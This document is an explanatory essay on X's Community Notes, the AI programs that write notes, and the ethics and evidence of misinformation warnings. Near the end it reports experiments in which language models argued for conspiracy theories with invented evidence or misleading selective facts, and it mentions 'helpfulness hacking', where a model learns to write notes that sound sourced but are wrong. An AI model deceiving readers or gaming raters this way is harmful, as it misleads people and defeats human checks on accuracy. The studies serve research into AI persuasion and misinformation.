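Contributors rate each proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. In the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) write in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side and reject the other side's, so a larger or more active side could decide which notes everyone saw.

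The bridging algorithm tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one camp. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which in words is

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The baseline is how favourable ratings are in general, and generosity is how readily a particular person rates notes as helpful. The last term is positive when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant and negative when they clash. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings people have given. The viewpoints it finds correspond closely to left and right, even though its inputs don't include anyone's politics. X displays a note if its helpfulness score passes a threshold.

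Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning ones +1, everyone is equally generous, the baseline is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.4. (All these numbers are invented for the example.)

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 76 of 80 | 35 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 2 of 20 | 35 of 50 |
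| All raters who find it helpful | 78% | 70% |
| Slant | −0.425 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.275 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but its score is only 0.275. That score is its average support across the two camps (95% in one and 10% in the other, or 52.5%) minus the baseline. The model attributes the rest of its popularity to slant. Fewer people like Note B, but they come equally from both camps, so X displays Note B instead.

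The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this effectively penalises notes with few ratings. If the pull had the weight of five ratings, it would multiply Note B's score by n / (n + 5), where n is the number of ratings. With 100 ratings, the score would be 0.43 and X would display the note. With ten, the score would be 0.30 and the note would stay hidden, even if the same share of each camp liked it.

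*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings to appear and about five for X to mark it unhelpful. A further filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) explains that such a note may have dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and still remain in the "needs more ratings" queue.

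These rules keep most notes hidden. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of all 1.76 million notes in X's open data up to March 2025, which found that more than 90% were never shown to the public. Many were not good enough to show or had too few readers to matter, but some were good. In simulations that Wack and colleagues cite, the algorithm hid more than 40% of helpful notes under realistic assumptions about raters.

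### What a note does once it appears

A displayed note has a large effect on its post. Slaughter and colleagues compared noted posts with similar posts to estimate what would have happened without the notes. They found that a note cut reposts by 46% and likes by 44% over the next 48 hours, as Wack and colleagues report. An earlier study led by Chuai, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103%. If 10 in 100 authors would have deleted a post anyway, about 18 would delete it with a note.

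These effects are larger than the 25% drop in willingness to share that warning labels produce in surveys. This may be partly because a note gives an explanation and a source. Delay weakens the effect here too. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by about half when they appeared within 12 hours, and hardly at all after 47 hours.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% reduces the total by only 9%. The same note would reduce the total by 23% if it appeared when half the audience had seen the post, but only 13.5% of the notes that X eventually displays appear that early.

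A correction could also help by making the person it corrects more careful. In August 2026, Chuai and colleagues published the largest test of this idea, which followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. For comparison, they used posts with a proposed note that X never displayed. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of misleading posts didn't detectably fall either.

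The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material before their first correction went on to publish 10.2% more posts than the comparison group. They may also have published 8.3% more misleading posts, though that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The study could not show why these accounts became more active.

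An LLM judged which posts were misleading, and it was poor at recognising true claims, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The corrections also date from October 2022 to June 2024, when people wrote all the notes. Still, nothing here suggests that a few well-placed notes would stop the most troublesome accounts from posting misleading claims. Notes seem to affect only the posts they are attached to, so it matters a great deal how many are written and how quickly they appear.

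### How an AI program becomes a note writer

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Anyone with an X account and a verified email address and phone number can connect a program, but it first has to pass a test. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks on the program's 50 most recent trial notes:

- At least 95% must contain working links.
- At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
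- At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of the notes X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth. The scores come from a small language model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without adding opinion.

The checks are fairly lenient, and none of them establishes that a note is accurate. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes for people to rate, and 19 of those accounts remained active.

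People can write a note on any post they like, but AI writers choose from four feeds that X supplies. A post enters a feed when users signal that they doubt it. X already uses questions to Grok as one such signal:

| Feed | Posts a day | What usually puts a post there | Median age of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests for a note | 10 hours |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests, but a weaker overall signal | 10 hours |
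| XL | 6,489 | One request for a note | 9 hours |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign of doubt, such as asking Grok whether the post is true | 3 hours |

The Small feed contains the posts most likely to get a note, but it is slow and narrow. It included only 24% of the posts on which X displayed a human-written note in June 2026, while the XXL feed included 73%. New writers start with the Small feed and have to earn access to the others through their record with raters.

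The same record determines how many notes a program may submit each day. X calculates a hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful, minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count. A program with 15 helpful and 3 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 12%. The daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
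| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

If raters reject eight of a program's last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two a day.

Quotas keep volunteers from being overwhelmed by bad notes, but they also reward programs for choosing subjects on which people agree. In Purnell's data, X displayed 22.2% of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment and 15.8% of those about politics. At those rates, a program that wrote only about celebrities and entertainment could submit 500 notes a day, and one that wrote only about politics could submit about 250. A program that wrote only about the most disputed election rumours would probably be allowed far fewer.

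### X's own writer takes over

The early AI writers belonged mostly to outsiders. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, described an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had published 1,143 notes since 1 September and become the programme's most prolific contributor. Its notes covered subjects as varied as the origin of the word "podcast" and a flag near the White House. At around that time, a count by Columbia University's Tow Center, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes that appeared each day. By May 2026, Indicator found that eight accounts were writing half of them:

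| Period | AI share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 5–10%, from eight accounts | Columbia Journalism Review |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9%, from all AI accounts | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| 2–29 June 2026 | 52%, from X's own writer | Miller and colleagues |

X's program, the Community Writer, runs several accounts. It has the same feeds and quotas as outside programs, but also a version of Grok that the company trained to write notes. For each post, one model predicts whether any note is likely to succeed. Two LLMs then search the web and X, and they draft notes unless they conclude that the post isn't misleading or that good sources are lacking.

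Other models filter the drafts. One compares each draft with notes that raters recently rejected. Another examines screenshots of the post and the cited pages, so a note saying a photo is old must link to a page that shows the same photo.

In four weeks of June, the XXL feed contained 682,889 posts. The prediction model let through 116,649 of them, and the LLMs drafted notes for 76,787. The filters discarded most of these drafts before volunteer raters saw them. The program submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved notes on 946.

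The program also watches the ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This helps explain why, in Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of all ratings. When a human writer leaves a failing note up, it keeps collecting ratings, so the difference comes partly from the program's early deletions. Those deletions still save volunteers time that they can spend on other notes.

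All six researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they were evaluating their own product. But X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can check the main figures, and Indicator's count for May makes the 52% credible. The researchers' view that AI writing adds to human writing deserves more caution. Miller and colleagues base it partly on the finding that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, but someone might have written one if an AI note had not already been there.

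Their own figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human ones. The number of notes X displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else, including other AI programs, produced about 89 notes for every 100 that people had produced before. The number of displayed notes written by people therefore probably fell by at least a tenth. Purnell found no decline in the number of notes people proposed up to March, but X's program grew mostly after that. Readers still see more notes overall, because the increase in AI notes is much larger than the likely loss of human ones.

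AI has improved speed less. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But each note then needs ratings, and in Purnell's data the median time from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. If a post enters the XXL feed after three hours and gets a note immediately, the note will typically appear about nine hours after the post. That is better than 15 hours, but much slower than software that labels posts by itself.

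### Are the AI notes any better?

The most careful comparison comes from Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one LLM to search for evidence and another, GPT-5 mini, to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

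Every political group rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. On average, left-leaning raters judged an AI note "helpful" 80% of the time, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% for raters in the middle, and 73% and 67% for those on the right. But X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%).

The main reason seems to be timing. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Late notes get less exposure, and the AI notes collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The algorithm's penalty then lowered their scores. Among notes written within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only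 about one in eight AI notes had a human note close enough in time for this comparison.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged both kinds of note. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were usually identical. The AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%. The advantage is small, but the result is impressive for a modest model that costs little to run. The program did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on AI-generated images and video, for which it had no specialised detection tools.

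Purnell, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes European-style content moderation rules, reached a result much more favourable to AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, X displayed 18.0% of 31,464 notes by AI writers and 8.9% of 392,451 human notes. The two studies compare AI with different sets of human notes, so their results don't really conflict. Li and Bakker used human notes on posts that the AI had also chosen, while Purnell included every human note on X, many of them on obscure posts that few raters saw.

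About 18% of the human notes in Purnell's data were "not misleading" notes, which X never displays and AI writers can't submit. Excluding them raises the human rate from 8.9% to about 11%, which narrows the gap with AI writers but doesn't close it.

Purnell prefers a measure that counts only notes with a final verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. The measure excludes notes that nobody rated, but it also excludes notes that the polarisation filter blocked, so it is a poor guide to how AI performs on divisive subjects.

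In both studies, people who disliked an AI note were more likely than critics of human notes to say that the post didn't need one. In Purnell's data, 50.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes gave this reason, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker noticed that their program often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally. An automatic labelling system would show readers many of these unnecessary warnings, whereas raters on X usually stop them.

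All these comparisons depend on what raters liked, and raters can like a note that is inaccurate. Before the launch, Li and colleagues, three of whom worked for X, warned about "helpfulness hacking", in which an LLM learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. It is somewhat reassuring that, among people who rated a note poorly, about the same share called it incorrect whether AI or a human wrote it. An earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. A similar audit of AI notes by professional fact-checkers would be more useful than another comparison of ratings.

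### The claims that stay unlabelled

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the AI writer monitors requests about US elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check one another's output. DiResta approves each note before raters see it.

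Finding evidence was harder than expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often explain incidents on Facebook or X, where the program can't easily read their posts. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts. On election day, the officials who could explain a new rumour are also busy running the vote.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a note will appear. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated the vote count. People cited the changing numbers as proof that the count was being rigged against candidate Spencer Pratt, and Elon Musk helped spread the claim. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published articles about it. People and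 AI programs proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear.

Note A in the earlier example failed for the same reason. In such cases, the algorithm cannot distinguish a partisan note from a correct note about a partisan subject. Better writing may win over some raters, but it won't help if one side rejects the facts.

Broader counts suggest that the Los Angeles case wasn't unusual. NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the X posts it checked for false claims about the midterms, leaving 93.1% without one, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). Those figures imply a sample of about 190 posts, but they don't separate posts on which nobody proposed a note from those on which raters failed to agree. A report on the 2024 presidential election, which Wack and colleagues cite, isolated the second problem and found that X never displayed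 74% of the accurate notes people had written. Many of the notes that X does display aren't about public affairs. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sorted about 27,000 notes by subject and found that fewer than half concerned hard news and only 22% dealt with politics and conflict.

Some notes go undisplayed because raters disagree, and others because raters avoid claims that are hard to check. Wack and colleagues took 2,250 posts about COVID-19 vaccines that had at least one proposed note, and asked 382 Americans how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. X displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts people judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those they judged hardest. Contributors had proposed just as many notes for the difficult claims, but the notes received fewer ratings, about 25 fewer for the hardest claims than for the easiest.

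Claims that are hard to check also tend to be easier to believe. In this sample, 10.5% of the posts that were easy to check received a note, but only 4.6% of those that were both hard to check and plausible did. So the system is weakest on the false claims most likely to fool people. Writing more notes doesn't solve this, and could make it worse if the extra notes compete for the same volunteers.

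Li and colleagues suggest using AI to make rating easier. For example, one model could write a criticism of a note and another a defence, so that volunteers don't have to judge the note from scratch. They also propose reusing an approved note on other posts that make the same claim. One set of ratings could then cover hundreds of copies, but a bad match would put a note on the wrong post, as happened with Facebook's labels after the attack on the Kyiv monastery.

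Meta's version of Community Notes went through its first nationwide US election in November 2026. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, concluded that volunteers behaved differently from the professionals they had replaced. Catching politicians is a gain, because Meta's old programme generally exempted their posts from fact-checking. But volunteers can agree on a note that only adds undisputed background, which can leave a false claim with a note that doesn't identify it as false.

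## Is a warning information, a nudge or manipulation?

A warning can be any of the three, depending on its design. A note with sources mostly informs readers. With a bare "false" tag, readers have to trust whoever put it there. A platform comes closest to manipulation when it shows a post to fewer people without telling users. Experiments suggest that AI changes minds mainly by supplying facts and arguments. But several leading models have been about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, so a convincing warning can still be wrong.

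### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion here means giving people reasons they can examine and reject. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that steers people predictably without removing options or changing incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, while banning junk food isn't.

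Manipulation is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, treat it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses. The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks the wrong lies in trying to give someone faulty thoughts or feelings, such as a fear that the facts don't justify. An advertisement that openly tries to frighten people could be manipulative on Noggle's account but not on the other.

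Epistemic paternalism ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) is interfering with what people read or believe, without asking them, to help them form true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who introduced the term in 1991, took examples from the courts, where a judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. The motive matters because a platform that labels a false claim about child safety to protect children is preventing harm to others, which needs a different defence from improving the parents' beliefs.

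The table applies these terms to five designs, assuming that the operator does want to improve readers' beliefs:

| Design | What the reader gets | Is it a nudge? | When is it manipulative? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced note | Reasons and links | Slightly, through its position | If it leaves out evidence that would change the verdict | Mildly, if nobody asked for it |
| Bare "false" tag | A verdict | Yes | If the operator hides serious doubts about the verdict | Yes |
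| Click-through screen | Usually a verdict, plus a delay | Yes, because it adds effort | If it exaggerates the danger | Yes, more than a tag |
| Quiet downranking | Nothing | Yes | If the platform conceals it | Yes, the most of the five |
| Chatbot that argues | Reasons and answers to objections | Hardly | If it hides its aim or selects facts to mislead | Not if the reader started the conversation |

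Downranking is the most debatable case. Readers can't resist an influence they don't notice, so concealed downranking fits the first account of manipulation fairly well. On Noggle's account it might not be manipulation, because it spares readers a false post without giving them a bad reason to believe anything. But readers may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone is making the claim.

### Belief on someone's say-so

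Suppose a post says that a local hospital has closed its emergency department, and a red tag beside it reads "False". The tag gives readers nothing to examine, so they can accept or reject the operator's authority but can't tell a good verdict from a bad one. If they accept the operator's authority, they change their minds without learning anything about the hospital.

Newspaper editors also ask for trust, but editors at rival papers make different mistakes. If three editors each wrongly dismiss 10% of true stories, and their mistakes are independent, all three will dismiss the same true story only 0.1% of the time. If three platforms used a single classifier with the same error rate, all three would wrongly dismiss the same 10% of true stories. The platforms could also put the classifier's verdict beside every copy of a claim within minutes, in front of hundreds of millions of people, which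 no editor has ever been able to do.

One reply is that people already take most of what they know on trust, including their own date of birth. Philosophers call this relying on testimony. They disagree about whether a listener needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, but few would defend trusting a speaker who is known to be wrong most of the time. How far a reader should trust a tag depends on its error rates:

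probability that a tagged claim is true = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × d)

Here p is how likely the reader thought the claim was to be true before seeing the tag, and f and d are, as before, the shares of true and false claims that the software flags. For the classifier in the earlier illustration, f is 10% and d is 90%. A reader who was 50% sure of a claim should drop to 10% on seeing the tag. A reader who was 98% sure should drop only to 84%, and so should still believe the claim.

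A bare tag gives readers neither error rate, so they can't make this adjustment even roughly. The appeal to testimony therefore justifies bare tags, and verdicts on click-through screens, only if the operator has shown they are reliable and told readers so. Sourced notes and chatbots depend less on testimony, though readers still have to trust them to quote their sources fairly. The appeal doesn't apply to downranking, because nobody tells the reader anything.

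Defenders of warnings also point out that feeds are never neutral. A platform has to show posts in some order, and Science Feedback's figures suggest that an order based on engagement tends to favour accounts that repeatedly post misinformation. This is the best defence of downranking, and it also applies to decisions about how prominent a note should be. It gives little support to tags, warning screens or chatbots, because a platform can easily avoid giving a verdict on a post. It doesn't justify secrecy either, since the platform could say which posts it ranks lower and why.

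The last reply is that a warning leaves the post readable. That is true of notes, tags and chatbots. It is less true of click-through screens, because the extra click also reduces sharing, and a downranked post is readable mainly by people who know to look for it. The reply also distinguishes warnings from censorship rather than from manipulation, since a person can read every word of a post and still reject it because of a mistaken tag.

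### Testing the case for automated fact-checkers

In their 2023 MIT essay *The Future of Fact-Checking*, Thwaites and Watkins defend automated fact-checkers as a way to help people reason. They imagine a father, David, who reads on Twitter that seat belts are dangerous for children, believes it, and stops making his children wear them.

Misinformation could lead to David's children being hurt, but Thwaites and Watkins argue that true claims can lead to physical harm too. The people injured at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 would have been hurt just as badly if the 2020 election really had been rigged. Thwaites and Watkins therefore suggest two other things that make misinformation distinctively bad. First, it gives people defective reasons for acting, so David's plan to protect his children defeats its own purpose. Second, it helps powerful people exploit those who trust them, as when donors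 gave more than $250 million after Donald Trump falsely said the election had been stolen.

The argument about physical harm shows only that harm alone can't justify a warning. Harm can still be part of the reason, because steering people away from a dangerous falsehood doesn't deprive them of knowledge, as it would if the claim were true. Thwaites and Watkins seem to need something like harm themselves when they later propose that software should check only "high-stakes" claims.

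Their idea of defective reasons is more useful, because it also sets a standard for warnings. A correct bare tag would get David to put his children back in seat belts, but his only reason would be the tag. A mistaken tag on a true post about seat belts would do him the same harm that the essay attributes to misinformation. Thwaites and Watkins discuss two objections to automated fact-checkers, complacency and bias, but don't treat ordinary error as a third. At the 16% precision in the earlier illustration, error would be the biggest problem.

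The worry about complacency comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. In the essay's example, Naomi reads that the Pfizer vaccine is safe and believes it because software would have flagged the post if it were false. On her way to be vaccinated, a protester tells her that the vaccine contains deadly chemicals, and she has no answer. (Whether people lose the skill of checking for themselves is a related question, covered earlier.) Thwaites and Watkins propose two remedies:

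- Software should check only high-stakes claims, so that readers can't assume an unflagged post is true.
- It should show the evidence behind each flag.

Neither remedy helps Naomi. A claim about vaccine safety would surely count as high-stakes, so she could still reason that software would have caught a false one, which is the implied truth effect again. Her post also has no evidence attached, because it has no flag. She would need a note that confirms the claim and explains why it is true.

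The second remedy would help David, because the flag on his post would come with crash statistics that he could look up. It also has good experimental support.

Thwaites and Watkins worry that developers' prejudices will affect which claims the software treats as worth checking. If it followed public interest, for example, it might check celebrity gossip before claims that stir up racial hatred. They recommend publishing the training data and funding more research, but concede that bias is hard to detect even when the data are open. Both proposals leave the choice of claims to whoever runs the system, a problem the next section discusses.

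### Facts do most of the persuading

If a warning persuades people by giving them reasons, it should work much less well without the reasons. Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested this.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo aimed at changing their minds, while a control group talked to it about something neutral. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Afterward, 27.4% of participants were below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect showed no sign of fading after two months.

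*Science*, which published the paper, later issued a caution about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the conversations still reduced belief by about 20%.

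The same team has since reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time for 1,290 believers. Two of the variations only checked the way the researchers measured belief. The others gave these results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
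| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other features may have small effects.

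The version without facts is the closest of these to a bare "false" tag, because the AI still said the theory was false. It relied on stories and appeals to empathy, and reduced belief about a third as much as the standard version. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since in a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 1.4 points even among those who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

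Authority explains some of the effect. The researchers pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even people with fairly low trust in AI lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants thought they were hearing from a person or an AI.

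Bare tags can still be useful. Short labels reduced belief in false headlines in Martel and Rand's experiments, probably because most readers have no settled opinion about a headline they have just seen. Someone who has believed a conspiracy theory for years needs more than a verdict, so an operator that wants to persuade such people has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to explain its warnings.

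The explanation can be a single message. In the second experiment, one tailored to the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. A note on a post can't respond to each reader's reasons, but it could address the most common ones.

### Convincing in either direction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method could spread false beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued either for or against it. Automated fact-checks rated about 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on the 100-point scale:

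| Model | When it argued against the theory | When it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The last three models were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 was too, but it usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since released stronger models, which may refuse more often or persuade better.

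One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

The participants had little sense of when the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than its arguments against them, and they thought it was about equally unbiased in both roles.

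This is why a warning's persuasiveness is no sign that it is true. Being convinced is evidence only if true conclusions convince people more often than false ones do. Suppose a reader thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being right, and then finds it convincing. If the system convinces people 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the chance stays at 50%. If it convinces them 60% of the time when right but only 25% of the time when wrong, the chance rises to about 71%. These percentages are invented, but in most of the experiments the AI was about as convincing when wrong as when right. The reader needs other evidence, such as the system's track record or a source that can be checked.

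These models were following instructions to mislead, which an honest operator wouldn't give. But a fact-checking program that reaches a wrong verdict by mistake can probably argue for it just as fluently. Readers who know little about the subject are the most likely to accept that argument.

Telling the AI to be accurate helped a great deal but didn't solve the problem. With that instruction, only 5.9% of GPT-4o's main checkable claims in favour of conspiracy theories were clearly false, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points. The model could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call "paltering". A warning could mislead in the same way. In 2013, a note saying that household income rose in the latest quarter would have been accurate and easy to source, but it would have left readers with the same mistaken impression as George Osborne's claim.

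The experiments also gave some grounds for optimism. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI debunked the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. In the fourth, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would publish a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points, while the three models that mostly complied with instructions to promote theories raised it by less than nine points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

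### Warning voters before a rumour reaches them

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), at Washington University in St. Louis, Caltech and Cambridge, tested AI-written warnings on a subject much closer to everyday misinformation. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* studies "prebunking", which means showing people a weakened version of a false claim, with the facts against it, before they see the full claim.

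Before the 2024 US election, researchers assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five rumours, about voter fraud, voter rolls, hacking, voting machines or the "blue shift", in which later counts favour Democrats. Some read a short AI-written article about the rumour, and others read one about remote work. Then everyone read an article promoting their assigned rumour. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) reports that the researchers adapted the articles promoting the rumours from real ones on the right-wing site Breitbart.

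Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had no warning, and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had one. The gap of about half a point was similar across parties, and a week later it was smaller but still statistically significant. Warned voters also lost less confidence in the national vote count, though that difference had faded by then.

The articles that AI wrote without human review worked about as well as those that people had reviewed. But the researchers had still made the important decisions. They chose five rumours they knew to be false, supplied facts from the federal election security agency, and revised the instructions until a draft needed no edits. Linegar told Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that it took many attempts to get the AI to weaken the claims without repeating them word for word.

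The study therefore shows that software can write effective warnings once someone has reached the right verdict, but not that software can reach the verdict itself. Given the results on conspiracy theories, the same method might turn people against a true claim if the operator supplied carefully selected facts.

A larger follow-up, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), gave 5,432 voters the same information either as an article or through a chatbot. Averaged over both formats, the warnings lowered belief in the targeted rumours by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. Articles did about as well as chatbots, but only 624 people were assigned to read an article, so the study could have missed a small difference.

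The warnings also lowered belief in rumours on a different election topic by 0.48 points, though participants had received no facts about that topic. They may have learned to recognise weak claims, or become more suspicious of alarming election stories. Their confidence in the national count rose at first, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything. Testing the warnings on true reports of election problems would show whether people had become more discerning.

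### Ways to leave the judgement to readers

Letting readers opt in to warnings removes most of the paternalism, because the operator asks them first. But it doesn't help the author of a wrongly flagged post, and few people sign up, as was the case with browser plugins. A platform could instead turn warnings on for everyone and let people turn them off. That would reach far more people, but mainly because most of them never change their settings, which makes the default a nudge.

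Visible sources are the best answer to the complaint about authority, since readers no longer have to trust the verdict blindly. Even readers who don't follow the links may benefit if journalists and critics do. But links can't show what a warning has left out. A tool that Forethought calls "rhetoric highlighting" might help, because it would mark insinuation, selective quotation and citations that don't support the text. Forethought roughly estimates that running it on everything a person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, and perhaps far more. Running it once on each warning would cost much less and could help the operator catch misleading warnings before anyone saw them.

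A warning could also state its uncertainty, such as "Probably false. About one in ten of these warnings is wrong." Readers could then decide how much to rely on it. The operator would have to measure the error rate honestly, and separately for each kind of claim, because a figure based on old health rumours would mislead readers about breaking news. The operator would also need to test the wording, because ChatGPT's vague expressions of doubt made some false headlines more believable in the experiment described earlier.

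Accuracy prompts remind users to think about accuracy without giving a verdict on any claim. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues describe messaging more than 5,000 Twitter users to ask how accurate a single non-political headline was. Afterwards, the users shared links from somewhat more reliable news sites. A prompt is a purer nudge than a label because it only redirects attention. It is also less objectionable, since users don't have to accept a verdict on authority and there is no classifier to misjudge the claim. But thinking harder won't help a reader who lacks the relevant facts. Someone who has never heard of squalene can't work out why the story about sharks and vaccines is false.

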